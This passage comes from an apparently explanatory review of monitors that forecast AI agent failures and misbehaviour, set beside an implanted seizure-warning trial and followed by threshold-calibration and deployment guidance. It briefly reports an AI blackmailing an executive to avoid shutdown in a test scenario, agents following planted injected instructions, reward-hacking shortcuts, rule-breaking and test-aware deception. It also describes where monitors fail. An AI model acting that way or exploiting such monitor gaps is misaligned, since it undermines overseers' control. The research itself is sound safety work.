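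The three safety classifiers did badly because they were trained on openly harmful text. The language models with a reasoning mode also tended to do worse when they used it. They often judged each step separately and missed the pattern, or trusted a step because it followed a formal procedure. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers removed annotators whose F1 was below 0.3.

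*PreAct-Bench* also estimates how the language models would perform if 8% of records were unethical. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in this test but missed 31% of the unethical records. Gemma3-27B missed 14%, but only 35% of its alarms were correct. The 8% is the estimated share of user requests that are malicious, and an agent's own misconduct is probably much rarer.

Two features of the data could reveal the labels. The researchers rewrote steps in the unethical records to remove suspicious phrases such as "frame as", but they did not rewrite the ethical ones, so a classifier could learn to recognise the rewriting. The unethical records also stop before the task is finished. Unless the ethical ones are cut at similar points, a monitor could do well by checking whether the task looks complete. Testing classifiers that use only word counts or the number of steps would show how much these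 clues help a classifier or monitor.

The setting also differs from monitoring a running agent. The percentages refer to the distance to the unethical step, which nobody knows in advance, so a deployed monitor would have to judge the record after every step.

### Warnings from the text of agent runs

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, built a monitor that uses no activations. It converts each step into a record of the action, the tool and the result, counts the words and word pairs, and passes them to a small recurrent network. The network updates its estimate after every step. It learns from a label that depends on a chosen horizon H:

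label at step t = 1 if the run fails and ends within H more steps, and 0 otherwise

The researchers set the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. They tested the monitor on four benchmarks, covering websites (WebArena), customer service (τ²-Bench), office and technical skills (SkillsBench) and command-line work (TerminalBench). In the table, "run left" is the average share of the run remaining at the first alarm, calculated from the published lead times and detection rates.

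| Benchmark | Failed runs caught, H = 3 | Run left | Failed runs caught, no limit on H | Run left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 7% | 66% | 61% |
| τ²-Bench | 100% | 17% | 88% | 63% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 8% | 70% | 80% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 23% | 88% | 71% |

Averaged over all horizons, the monitor caught 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Random alarms that flagged 10% of successful runs would catch about 10% of failed runs of the same length, so the monitor did clearly better than chance. Its actual false-alarm rate reached 13.1% in one setting on τ²-Bench.

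The lead times are less informative, because Huang and colleagues measure them from the end of the run. In their main example, the alarm comes at step 13 and the run ends at step 20, so the lead is seven steps. But if the mistake that caused the failure had happened at step 5, the alarm would have come eight steps after it. The data record only whether each run failed, so nobody can tell how many alarms came before the mistake.

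The longest lead times may also reflect the task more than the run. Every task in the test set also appears in the training set, and SkillsBench and TerminalBench have only 89 tasks each. A monitor that has learned which tasks agents usually fail can raise an alarm near the start. Such an alarm could help an operator decide which tasks to assign to the agent, but it isn't a sign that this run is going wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on new tasks or new agents.

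"Failure" here means an uncompleted task, which is very different from deception or harm. Between 34% and 78% of runs failed, depending on the benchmark. An agent can also complete its task by breaking the rules. The researchers checked 265 successful retail runs against five rules and found that 21 had broken at least one.

### Intention, situation or test

A score that rises before a bad action may reflect an intention to act or a situation in which bad actions are common. *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, from the agent security company Zenity Labs, reports three experiments on this problem.

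In the first, the researchers compared a normal model with a copy trained to misbehave. They gave both the same prompts and used the average difference between their activations as a "misalignment direction". This direction separated the two models perfectly, even on prompts not used to compute it. They then tested it on the normal model, both when they forced its answer to begin with harmful advice and when they ran it as an agent under pressure to misbehave. It raised no alarm in either case. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) appears to summarise the same work, and reports alarms in 0 of 342 forced answers and 0 of 143 agent contexts in which the model then acted unsafely.

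This result is due to the training data. Every example was labelled "normal model" or "altered model", so the trained direction identifies which model is running. No example showed the normal model behaving badly. The experiment shows that this method fails, but a normal model's activations may still contain warning signs of bad behaviour.

The second experiment did find a limited warning signal. The researchers started the model's answer with 15 to 55% of a harmful response and tried to predict whether the model would continue it or correct itself. Always predicting a correction was right 76% of the time. The best probe was about 5 percentage points more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when they trained the probe on one subject, such as medicine, and tested it on another, such as law, it was no better than the baseline in five of six pairings. The probe also predicted only whether a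 failure would continue, because the harmful text had already begun.

In the third experiment, a model discovered that it would be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. A direction that represents desperation became more active as the story escalated. Adding that direction to the activations raised the rate of blackmail from about 5% to 20%, but adding a random direction of the same size raised it to 17%. Directions for unrelated concepts such as geography also raised the rate. Li and colleagues' 56% result would be more convincing if they had run the same control.

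The researchers also compared two versions of the story that were identical for 12,704 tokens. The activations had to be the same until the texts diverged, and Zenity Labs takes this as evidence that the signal reacts to the story rather than predicting the outcome. But the difference came from a later message, which no monitor could have predicted.

Zenity Labs concludes that forecasts made before an action work only on data similar to the training data. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports a more encouraging result for a simpler failure. Its probes predicted three steps ahead whether an agent in a text-based household game would fail its task, with an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC stayed at 0.939 or higher after the researchers removed information about the step number. The activations also revealed which task the agent was doing, so comparing runs of the same task would be a useful further check.

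Sinha shows how to test whether a probe predicts an agent's decision to act unsafely or only detects a dangerous situation. In the study, an agent received tool outputs containing planted instructions, which it sometimes followed. A probe trained to separate unsafe runs from all others flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the action, but it also flagged all 99 runs in which the agent ignored the planted instructions, because it had learned to detect the instructions. When Sinha retrained probes only on runs that contained the instructions, the best one predicted the agent's choice up to two steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.853, about the same as the 0.855 reached by a classifier that counted words and word pairs in the visible text.

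*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) separated harmless prompts from ones that seek passwords and other credentials before the model wrote anything. The paper describes its results as preliminary, and they may also show only that the prompts differ. In *probing for calibrated rare action*, a forum post about detecting a model that deliberately acts only rarely, a classifier based on word counts in the prompts scored 0.90, higher than the probe's 0.83.

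Even an agent with a real tendency to misbehave may not do so at its next step. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied agents trained to different degrees to earn credit without doing the task. Their version of a household game offered shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader. The agents with the highest average internal score for cheating did not cheat the most.

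The internal score still had some value as a forecast. Only about 2.5% of steps came just before a shortcut. Using this score alone, the researchers flagged the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk and caught 68% of the shortcuts. Random flags would have caught 20%. But about 11 in 12 of the flags were false alarms. For the broader category of bad actions, the score was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty and information about the agent's situation raised the AUROC to 0.667.

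A probe may also detect that the model believes it is being tested. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents that had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. Another model looked for signs that the agents suspected a test and found them in 140 of 350 cases. One agent wrote, "This is a constructed simulation." Among the agents that deceived, those that voiced suspicion made false claims as often as the others.

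If suspicion is more common in the deceptive examples used to train a probe, the probe can learn to detect suspicion and then miss deception in ordinary use. A developer can check for this by testing whether the probe still distinguishes deceptive from honest runs among agents that voiced suspicion, and separately among those that did not. Sinha separated planted instructions from the decision to follow them in the same way. Even if the probe passes, it could still be detecting suspicion that the agents didn't voice.

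## Deciding whether a monitor is good enough to deploy

The developer of a language model monitor has to decide how well it must perform before deploying it. The people running the first trial of an implanted device that warns of coming seizures had to make the same decision before they let patients see its warnings. The trial began in 2010 at three hospitals in Melbourne. Surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of the brain in 15 patients whose drugs had not controlled their seizures. A handheld unit showed a red light for high risk, white for moderate and blue for low.

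### The first implanted warning device

At first the device, made by the Seattle company NeuroVista, kept its lights off and only recorded while engineers fitted an algorithm to each patient's own seizures. They switched the warnings on if the algorithm passed a test on those recordings. According to *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*, written by members of the development team, the red light needed a sensitivity above 65% and had to do better than chance. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the sensitivity could not be "statistically inferior" to 65%, and that chance meant a random predictor that spent the same time in warning.

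The wording matters when there are few seizures to test on. An algorithm that predicted only two of five seizures would not be statistically inferior to 65%, because its true sensitivity could still be that high. A stricter version would require 95% confidence that the sensitivity is above 65%. To meet it, an algorithm would have to be tested on at least seven seizures, and with only seven it would have to predict them all. In practice, the algorithms that passed had estimated sensitivities of 65 to 100%.

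One patient had the device removed before the test, and three of the other 14 failed it. Of the 11 who received warnings, one lost the device after an infection. The remaining ten had very different results, as these five show:

| Seizures while warnings were on | Share that began under a red light | Time under a red light |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3% |
| 7 | 86% | 27% |
| 21 | 71% | 41% |
| 109 | 54% | 17% |
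| 49 | 18% | 11% |

Across the ten patients, sensitivity averaged 66% and the red light was on 23% of the time. For six of them, sensitivity was below the 65% used in the test. Sensitivity tended to be lower for patients with many seizures, so only about 53% of all the seizures began while the red light was on.

The blue light, which five patients had, was more reliable. Its negative predictive value was 98 to 100%, so almost none of the periods it marked as low risk contained a seizure. That figure is easier to reach because most periods contain no seizure. Still, the patient whose red light caught only 18% of seizures may have found the blue light more useful, since it was on 48% of the time.

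The device also caused 11 adverse events in the first four months, two of them serious, and two more serious ones within the year. After four months of warnings, the trial found no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life. Ten patients are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result shows that a monitor can predict better than chance without measurably helping the people who use it.

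Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the patients. Four had gained confidence, one of whom said she could now cook and shower safely. A fifth ignored the device. The sixth became depressed because "it was always beeping and always red", and said it made her feel sick all the time. Average sensitivity and time in warning would not have revealed these effects.

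NeuroVista dissolved after the trial and surgeons removed the devices, which disappointed several patients. Andrzejak and colleagues report that regulators did not know how to assess a device that warns but does not treat, and that this delayed further trials for years. Medical Economics (2025) reported in April that US regulators had approved Minder, an implant that records brain activity continuously. Minder's maker still listed forecasting among its plans.

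### What patients and carers would accept

In surveys, patients ask for better performance than NeuroVista's device delivered. *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy* concludes from several surveys that patients want more than 90% of seizures detected or predicted and less than one false alarm a day. A review of *preferences and user experiences of wearable devices in epilepsy*, covering 22 studies and 3,299 people, also found demand for at least 90% sensitivity. Most of this research concerns devices that detect seizures, which is easier than predicting them.

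Patients object more to a missed seizure than to a false alarm. Grzeskowiak and Dumanis (2021), in *Seizure Forecasting: Patient and Caregiver Perspectives*, surveyed 418 people with epilepsy and 234 carers. After a false alarm, 65% said they would probably keep using a forecasting device, compared with 52% after a seizure on a day of low forecast risk. *A Patient Perspective on Seizure Detection and Forecasting* cites a survey in which only 32% were "very likely" to continue after one false alarm, and 25% after one missed seizure.

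People with epilepsy differ in how much notice of a seizure they want. In Grzeskowiak and Dumanis's survey, people with several seizures a year preferred more than a day's notice, while those with daily seizures preferred hourly warnings. Andrzejak and colleagues cite other surveys in which patients preferred three to five minutes, because a longer wait is stressful.

These answers are a weak basis for a fixed requirement. Grzeskowiak and Dumanis recruited through the US Epilepsy Foundation's channels, and most respondents had never used such a device. Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six patients, and four of them valued a device that, on average, fell well short of 90%. A developer who wants to know how many interruptions users or reviewers will tolerate should run a pilot as well as a survey.

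### What a claim about a monitor has to state

Gao starts from the evidence when considering the same decision. Before testing, the developer writes down eight things that together determine what the result will mean. The table shows them for the earlier test, in which an agent reads malicious instructions planted in a tool's output.

| Item | What the developer has to fix | Choice in this test |
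|---|---|---|
| Target | The event to predict | The agent carries out the planted instructions |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations may read | Everything visible up to and including the planted text |
| Identity | Which cases must stay together in the data split | All attempts at the same user task |
| Timing | When the monitor reads its score | Just after the agent reads the planted text, before it acts |
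| Unit | What one false alarm counts against | One case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator | What the monitor has to beat | Word patterns, tool information and forecasts by a larger model |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | 100 separate cases with safe attempts |
| Cost | What alarms and misses cost | Only their rates, since Gao measured no costs |

Changing any item changes the claim. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case and reset the threshold, the text-based comparator caught 5 of 14 failures at a 5% false-alarm budget. With ten attempts per case, it caught 2 of 38.

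Gao then distinguishes three levels of claim. The lowest, "representation accessibility", requires only that a probe ranks new cases well, which shows that the information is present in the activations. "Restricted predictive value" also requires the activations to improve on a competent monitor that reads the visible text at the same moment. An operator needs the third level, "alarm-policy validity", which requires a threshold fixed in advance, a false-alarm rate that stays within the set limit on test data, enough failures to measure sensitivity, and a statement of costs. Even this does not show that acting on the alarms helps. Gao cites work in which a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could make an agent less successful once the system acted on the critic's warnings.

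### Four tests and no valid alarm policy

Gao applied these requirements to four existing datasets. The monitors in the table combine activations with text features. Each cell gives the share of target cases caught, followed by the actual false-alarm rate.

| Dataset and target | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure: the prompt is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64%, 0.7% | 74%, 2.3% |
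| LASR: the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72%, 2.4% | 78%, 9.1% |
| AgentDojo: the agent will follow planted instructions | 0.799 | 3%, 0% | 58%, 20% |
| ST-WebAgentBench: a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had required at least 80% sensitivity at both budgets, and no monitor reached it. The first two datasets support restricted predictive value. At the 5% budget, adding activations to the text features raised sensitivity by 26 percentage points for high-stakes prompts and by 11 points for refusals. The two agent datasets support only the lowest level.

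The failures have different causes. For high-stakes prompts, the threshold was very cautious. The monitor had 64% sensitivity and raised false alarms on only 0.7% of ordinary prompts, so a threshold that used the full 5% allowance would probably catch more. For refusals, the cautious threshold explains only part of the shortfall, because aiming for 5% false alarms would have raised the activation probe's sensitivity from 72% to 75%, still below the requirement.

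On AgentDojo, the activation probe's threshold did not transfer to new tasks. It was set for a 10% false-alarm budget but raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (19%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of that many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. At the 5% budget, every failure that any of the three main monitors caught involved the messaging tool Slack, so the overall rates are weak evidence of protection elsewhere. A second probe, which averages activations over the whole request, reached an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 failing cases at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget.

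Choosing a monitor by AUROC can mean picking the wrong one. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% false-alarm budget its sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarms fell. The same approach failed at the 5% budget, where sensitivity dropped to 57%.

Gao chose the 80% requirement, and a monitor that catches 64% of cases could be well worth having if its alarms take little work to check. Both agent tests also had fewer cases than planned. The audit therefore shows that these four sets of results don't support an alarm policy, but it leaves open whether activation monitors can support one.

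### How many healthy cases a threshold needs

ST-WebAgentBench has no threshold in the table because it had too few healthy cases to set one. Suppose a developer scores m healthy calibration cases and sets the threshold at the highest score. The true false-alarm rate exceeds the budget α only if none of the m cases came from the top α of healthy scores. Each case misses that top group with probability 1 − α, so the probability of a bad threshold is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep it at or below 5%, the developer needs

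m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

Gao calls the result a certified threshold. ST-WebAgentBench had 23 healthy calibration cases, too few even for a 10% budget.

| False-alarm budget | Healthy cases for 95% confidence | Healthy cases if the budget need hold only on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

At these minimum sizes, the threshold has to equal the highest healthy score. More cases allow a lower threshold and therefore better sensitivity. With the 372 calibration cases for refusals, Gao could set the threshold for the 5% budget at the twelfth-highest score, leaving 11 cases (3%) above it.

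The cases have to be independent, so 59 responses to the same prompt are not enough. If the unit is a whole agent task, the developer needs 59 different tasks and the highest score from each. Large samples are harder to collect for agents than for a busy chatbot, which can supply 2,995 unrelated conversations in minutes. The formula doesn't measure sensitivity, and it can't be relied on if deployment traffic differs from the calibration cases, as happened on AgentDojo.

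The last column of the table comes from a weaker guarantee called conformal risk control. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare it with a guarantee at a chosen confidence level. If F of n healthy calibration cases would trigger a false alarm, conformal risk control accepts the threshold when

(F + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the rate can exceed the budget for a particular set. With 19 healthy cases and the threshold at their highest score, there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above 5%. A developer who will set one threshold and rely on it for months has good reason to use the stronger guarantee, despite its extra requirements.

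Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on mathematical reasoning and on harmful conversations. They used one threshold for the entire response and counted an alarm at any step as an alarm for the whole response, so the guarantee covers repeated checks. Both methods kept false alarms within their targets. They flagged wrong mathematical solutions about halfway through, earlier than more complicated statistical tests, but those tests caught more errors. The researchers did not mark where the errors began, so we can't tell whether the alarms came before them.

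No calibration method can make up for a weak score. On harmful text, a classifier trained to judge partial responses caught nearly every unsafe response, while a general safety classifier tested on another dataset always caught fewer than 80%. In mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate checking model with the generating model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation. At a 30% false-alarm rate, sensitivity fell from above 90% to around 50%. They did not test activations, but their methods would also work with a probe's score.

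### When an alarm justifies acting

Whether a sensitivity of 64% is good enough depends on what the operator does with an alarm. Let q be the probability that a failure follows, L the loss it would cause, e the share of failures the intervention prevents, and c the cost of intervening. Acting saves q × e × L on average and costs c, so it is worthwhile if

q > c / (e × L)

In a hypothetical case, a failure causes a loss of 200 and interventions prevent 80% of failures. Resampling the response, which causes a loss of 1, is justified when the probability of failure, q, is above 1/160, or about 0.6%. Blocking it, which causes a loss of 20, is justified when q is above 20/160, or 12.5%.

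The same probe can trigger both resampling and blocking if each has its own threshold. In the earlier example with one failure in 1,000 responses, a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of healthy responses made 1.6% of alarms correct. That is enough to justify resampling but far too little to justify blocking. A stricter threshold had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and caught only 40% of failures, but 29% of its alarms were correct, which would justify blocking.

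The rule compares an intervention only with doing nothing, so choosing between interventions requires comparing their net benefits. If resampling and blocking both prevented 80% of failures, resampling would always be better because it carries a smaller penalty. If blocking instead prevents every failure, its net benefit is 200q − 20, compared with 160q − 1 for resampling, so blocking is better only when q exceeds 47.5%.

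The value of e also depends on the state that triggered the alarm. In the bridge example, 75% of answers that reached "Its designer was" went on to invent a name, so resampling from there prevents only a quarter of the failures. At that value of e, the minimum q for resampling rises from 0.6% to 2%.

The loss, L, is the hardest number to estimate. For a repetition loop, it is mostly computing time, which an operator can price. For an agent that leaks a customer list, estimates could differ by a factor of ten. If L were 2,000 instead of 200, blocking would be justified when the probability of misbehaviour exceeded 1.25%. If L were 20, blocking would always cost more than it saved. An operator should check whether the decision changes across the plausible range of losses before making small improvements to the probe.

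Finally, q has to be a real probability. If the developer has not recalibrated the probe's scores to the true failure rate, following the rule may lead them to act much too often.

### From silent running to blocking

Operators can introduce a monitor in stages, starting with actions that do little harm if the alarm is wrong.

| Stage | What happens after an alarm | What the operator should know before moving on |
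|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The software records it and does nothing else | The false-alarm rate on real traffic |
| Second monitor | A slower, more accurate monitor checks the case | How many alarms it confirms, and the delay it adds |
| Reversible action | The software resamples the text or pauses the agent | How many failures this prevents, and how users respond |
| Blocking | The software ends the response or refuses the action | Whether blocked users can appeal, and whether the alarms fall mainly on one group or topic |

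NeuroVista's recording phase served as silent running, and three patients never received warnings because theirs had failed the test. For a language model, this stage gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate but a poor estimate of sensitivity, because missed failures are hard to find. In 100,000 responses with 100 failures, a monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate misses 20 failures, which are spread among about 95,000 responses without an alarm. A reviewer would have to read roughly 4,700 of those responses, on average, to find one failure. Planting known failures in the traffic and reviewing more of the responses that scored just below the threshold is more efficient.

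Failures still reach users during silent running. That may be unacceptable if a single failure could be catastrophic. The operator can then keep an existing safeguard in place and run the new monitor alongside it.

Even a reversible action can affect users. Resampling may replace a good answer with a worse one, and a paused agent may miss a deadline. At this stage the operator should compare users' results with and without the intervention, as the NeuroVista trial did when it measured quality of life.

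In 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic described probes meant to detect misuse of their public models. Anthropic's system fits the second stage, since its probe only selects exchanges for a more accurate classifier to check. Neither company's probes are meant to forecast fabrication or deception by the model itself, so their use in production is not evidence that such forecasts are ready to deploy.

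### When a successful intervention hides the evidence

Once operators act on a monitor's alarms, its record becomes hard to interpret. Suppose 30 of every 100 alarms would have been followed by a failure, and intervening prevents 80% of those failures. The operators see only six failures per 100 alarms. If they took 6% as the value of q, they would conclude that blocking, which needs 12.5%, was no longer worthwhile, although the true value is 30%.

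Retraining makes this worse if the developer labels the 24 prevented failures as healthy, because the next probe will learn to treat their warning signs as harmless. A doctor has the same difficulty when a patient takes medication after a seizure warning and no seizure follows, since the doctor can't tell whether the medication worked or the warning was false.

The developer can let the original text response continue where no user sees it, or run many continuations from the point of the alarm. Doing either for an agent requires a simulated environment.

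If neither is possible, the operator can skip the intervention for a random share of alarms. With 1,000 alarms and a 10% share, 100 cases go ahead without intervention and about 30 fail, which gives a rough estimate of the true failure rate. The intervention would have prevented about 24 of those failures. Allowing them may be acceptable for repetition loops or minor factual errors, but not for leaked data.

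Intervening can also change which cases the monitor encounters. Gao's agent made all ten attempts at each task regardless of the monitor's score. A system that stops at the first alarm never makes the later attempts, so Gao says it needs separate calibration and testing.

### Recertifying after an update

The certified threshold applies to only one version of the language model. In earlier examples, an update raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15% while AUROC barely changed. NeuroVista's engineers had a similar problem even without a software update, and had to retrain many patients' algorithms about every four months.

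After an update, the operator should run the monitor silently again and repeat the earlier checks on stored healthy and failing prompts. For a 1% budget, the healthy set needs at least 299 independent cases. If users can't go without protection, the old model can stay in service until the new threshold is ready.

Frequent updates weaken the guarantee, and Gao warns that it does not cover a series of redeployments. An operator who recertifies at 95% confidence after each of 12 independent updates has up to a 46% chance of setting at least one threshold that exceeds the budget. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the 12 updates corrects for this, but each update then needs 107 healthy cases instead of 59 for a 5% budget, or 546 instead of 299 for a 1% budget.
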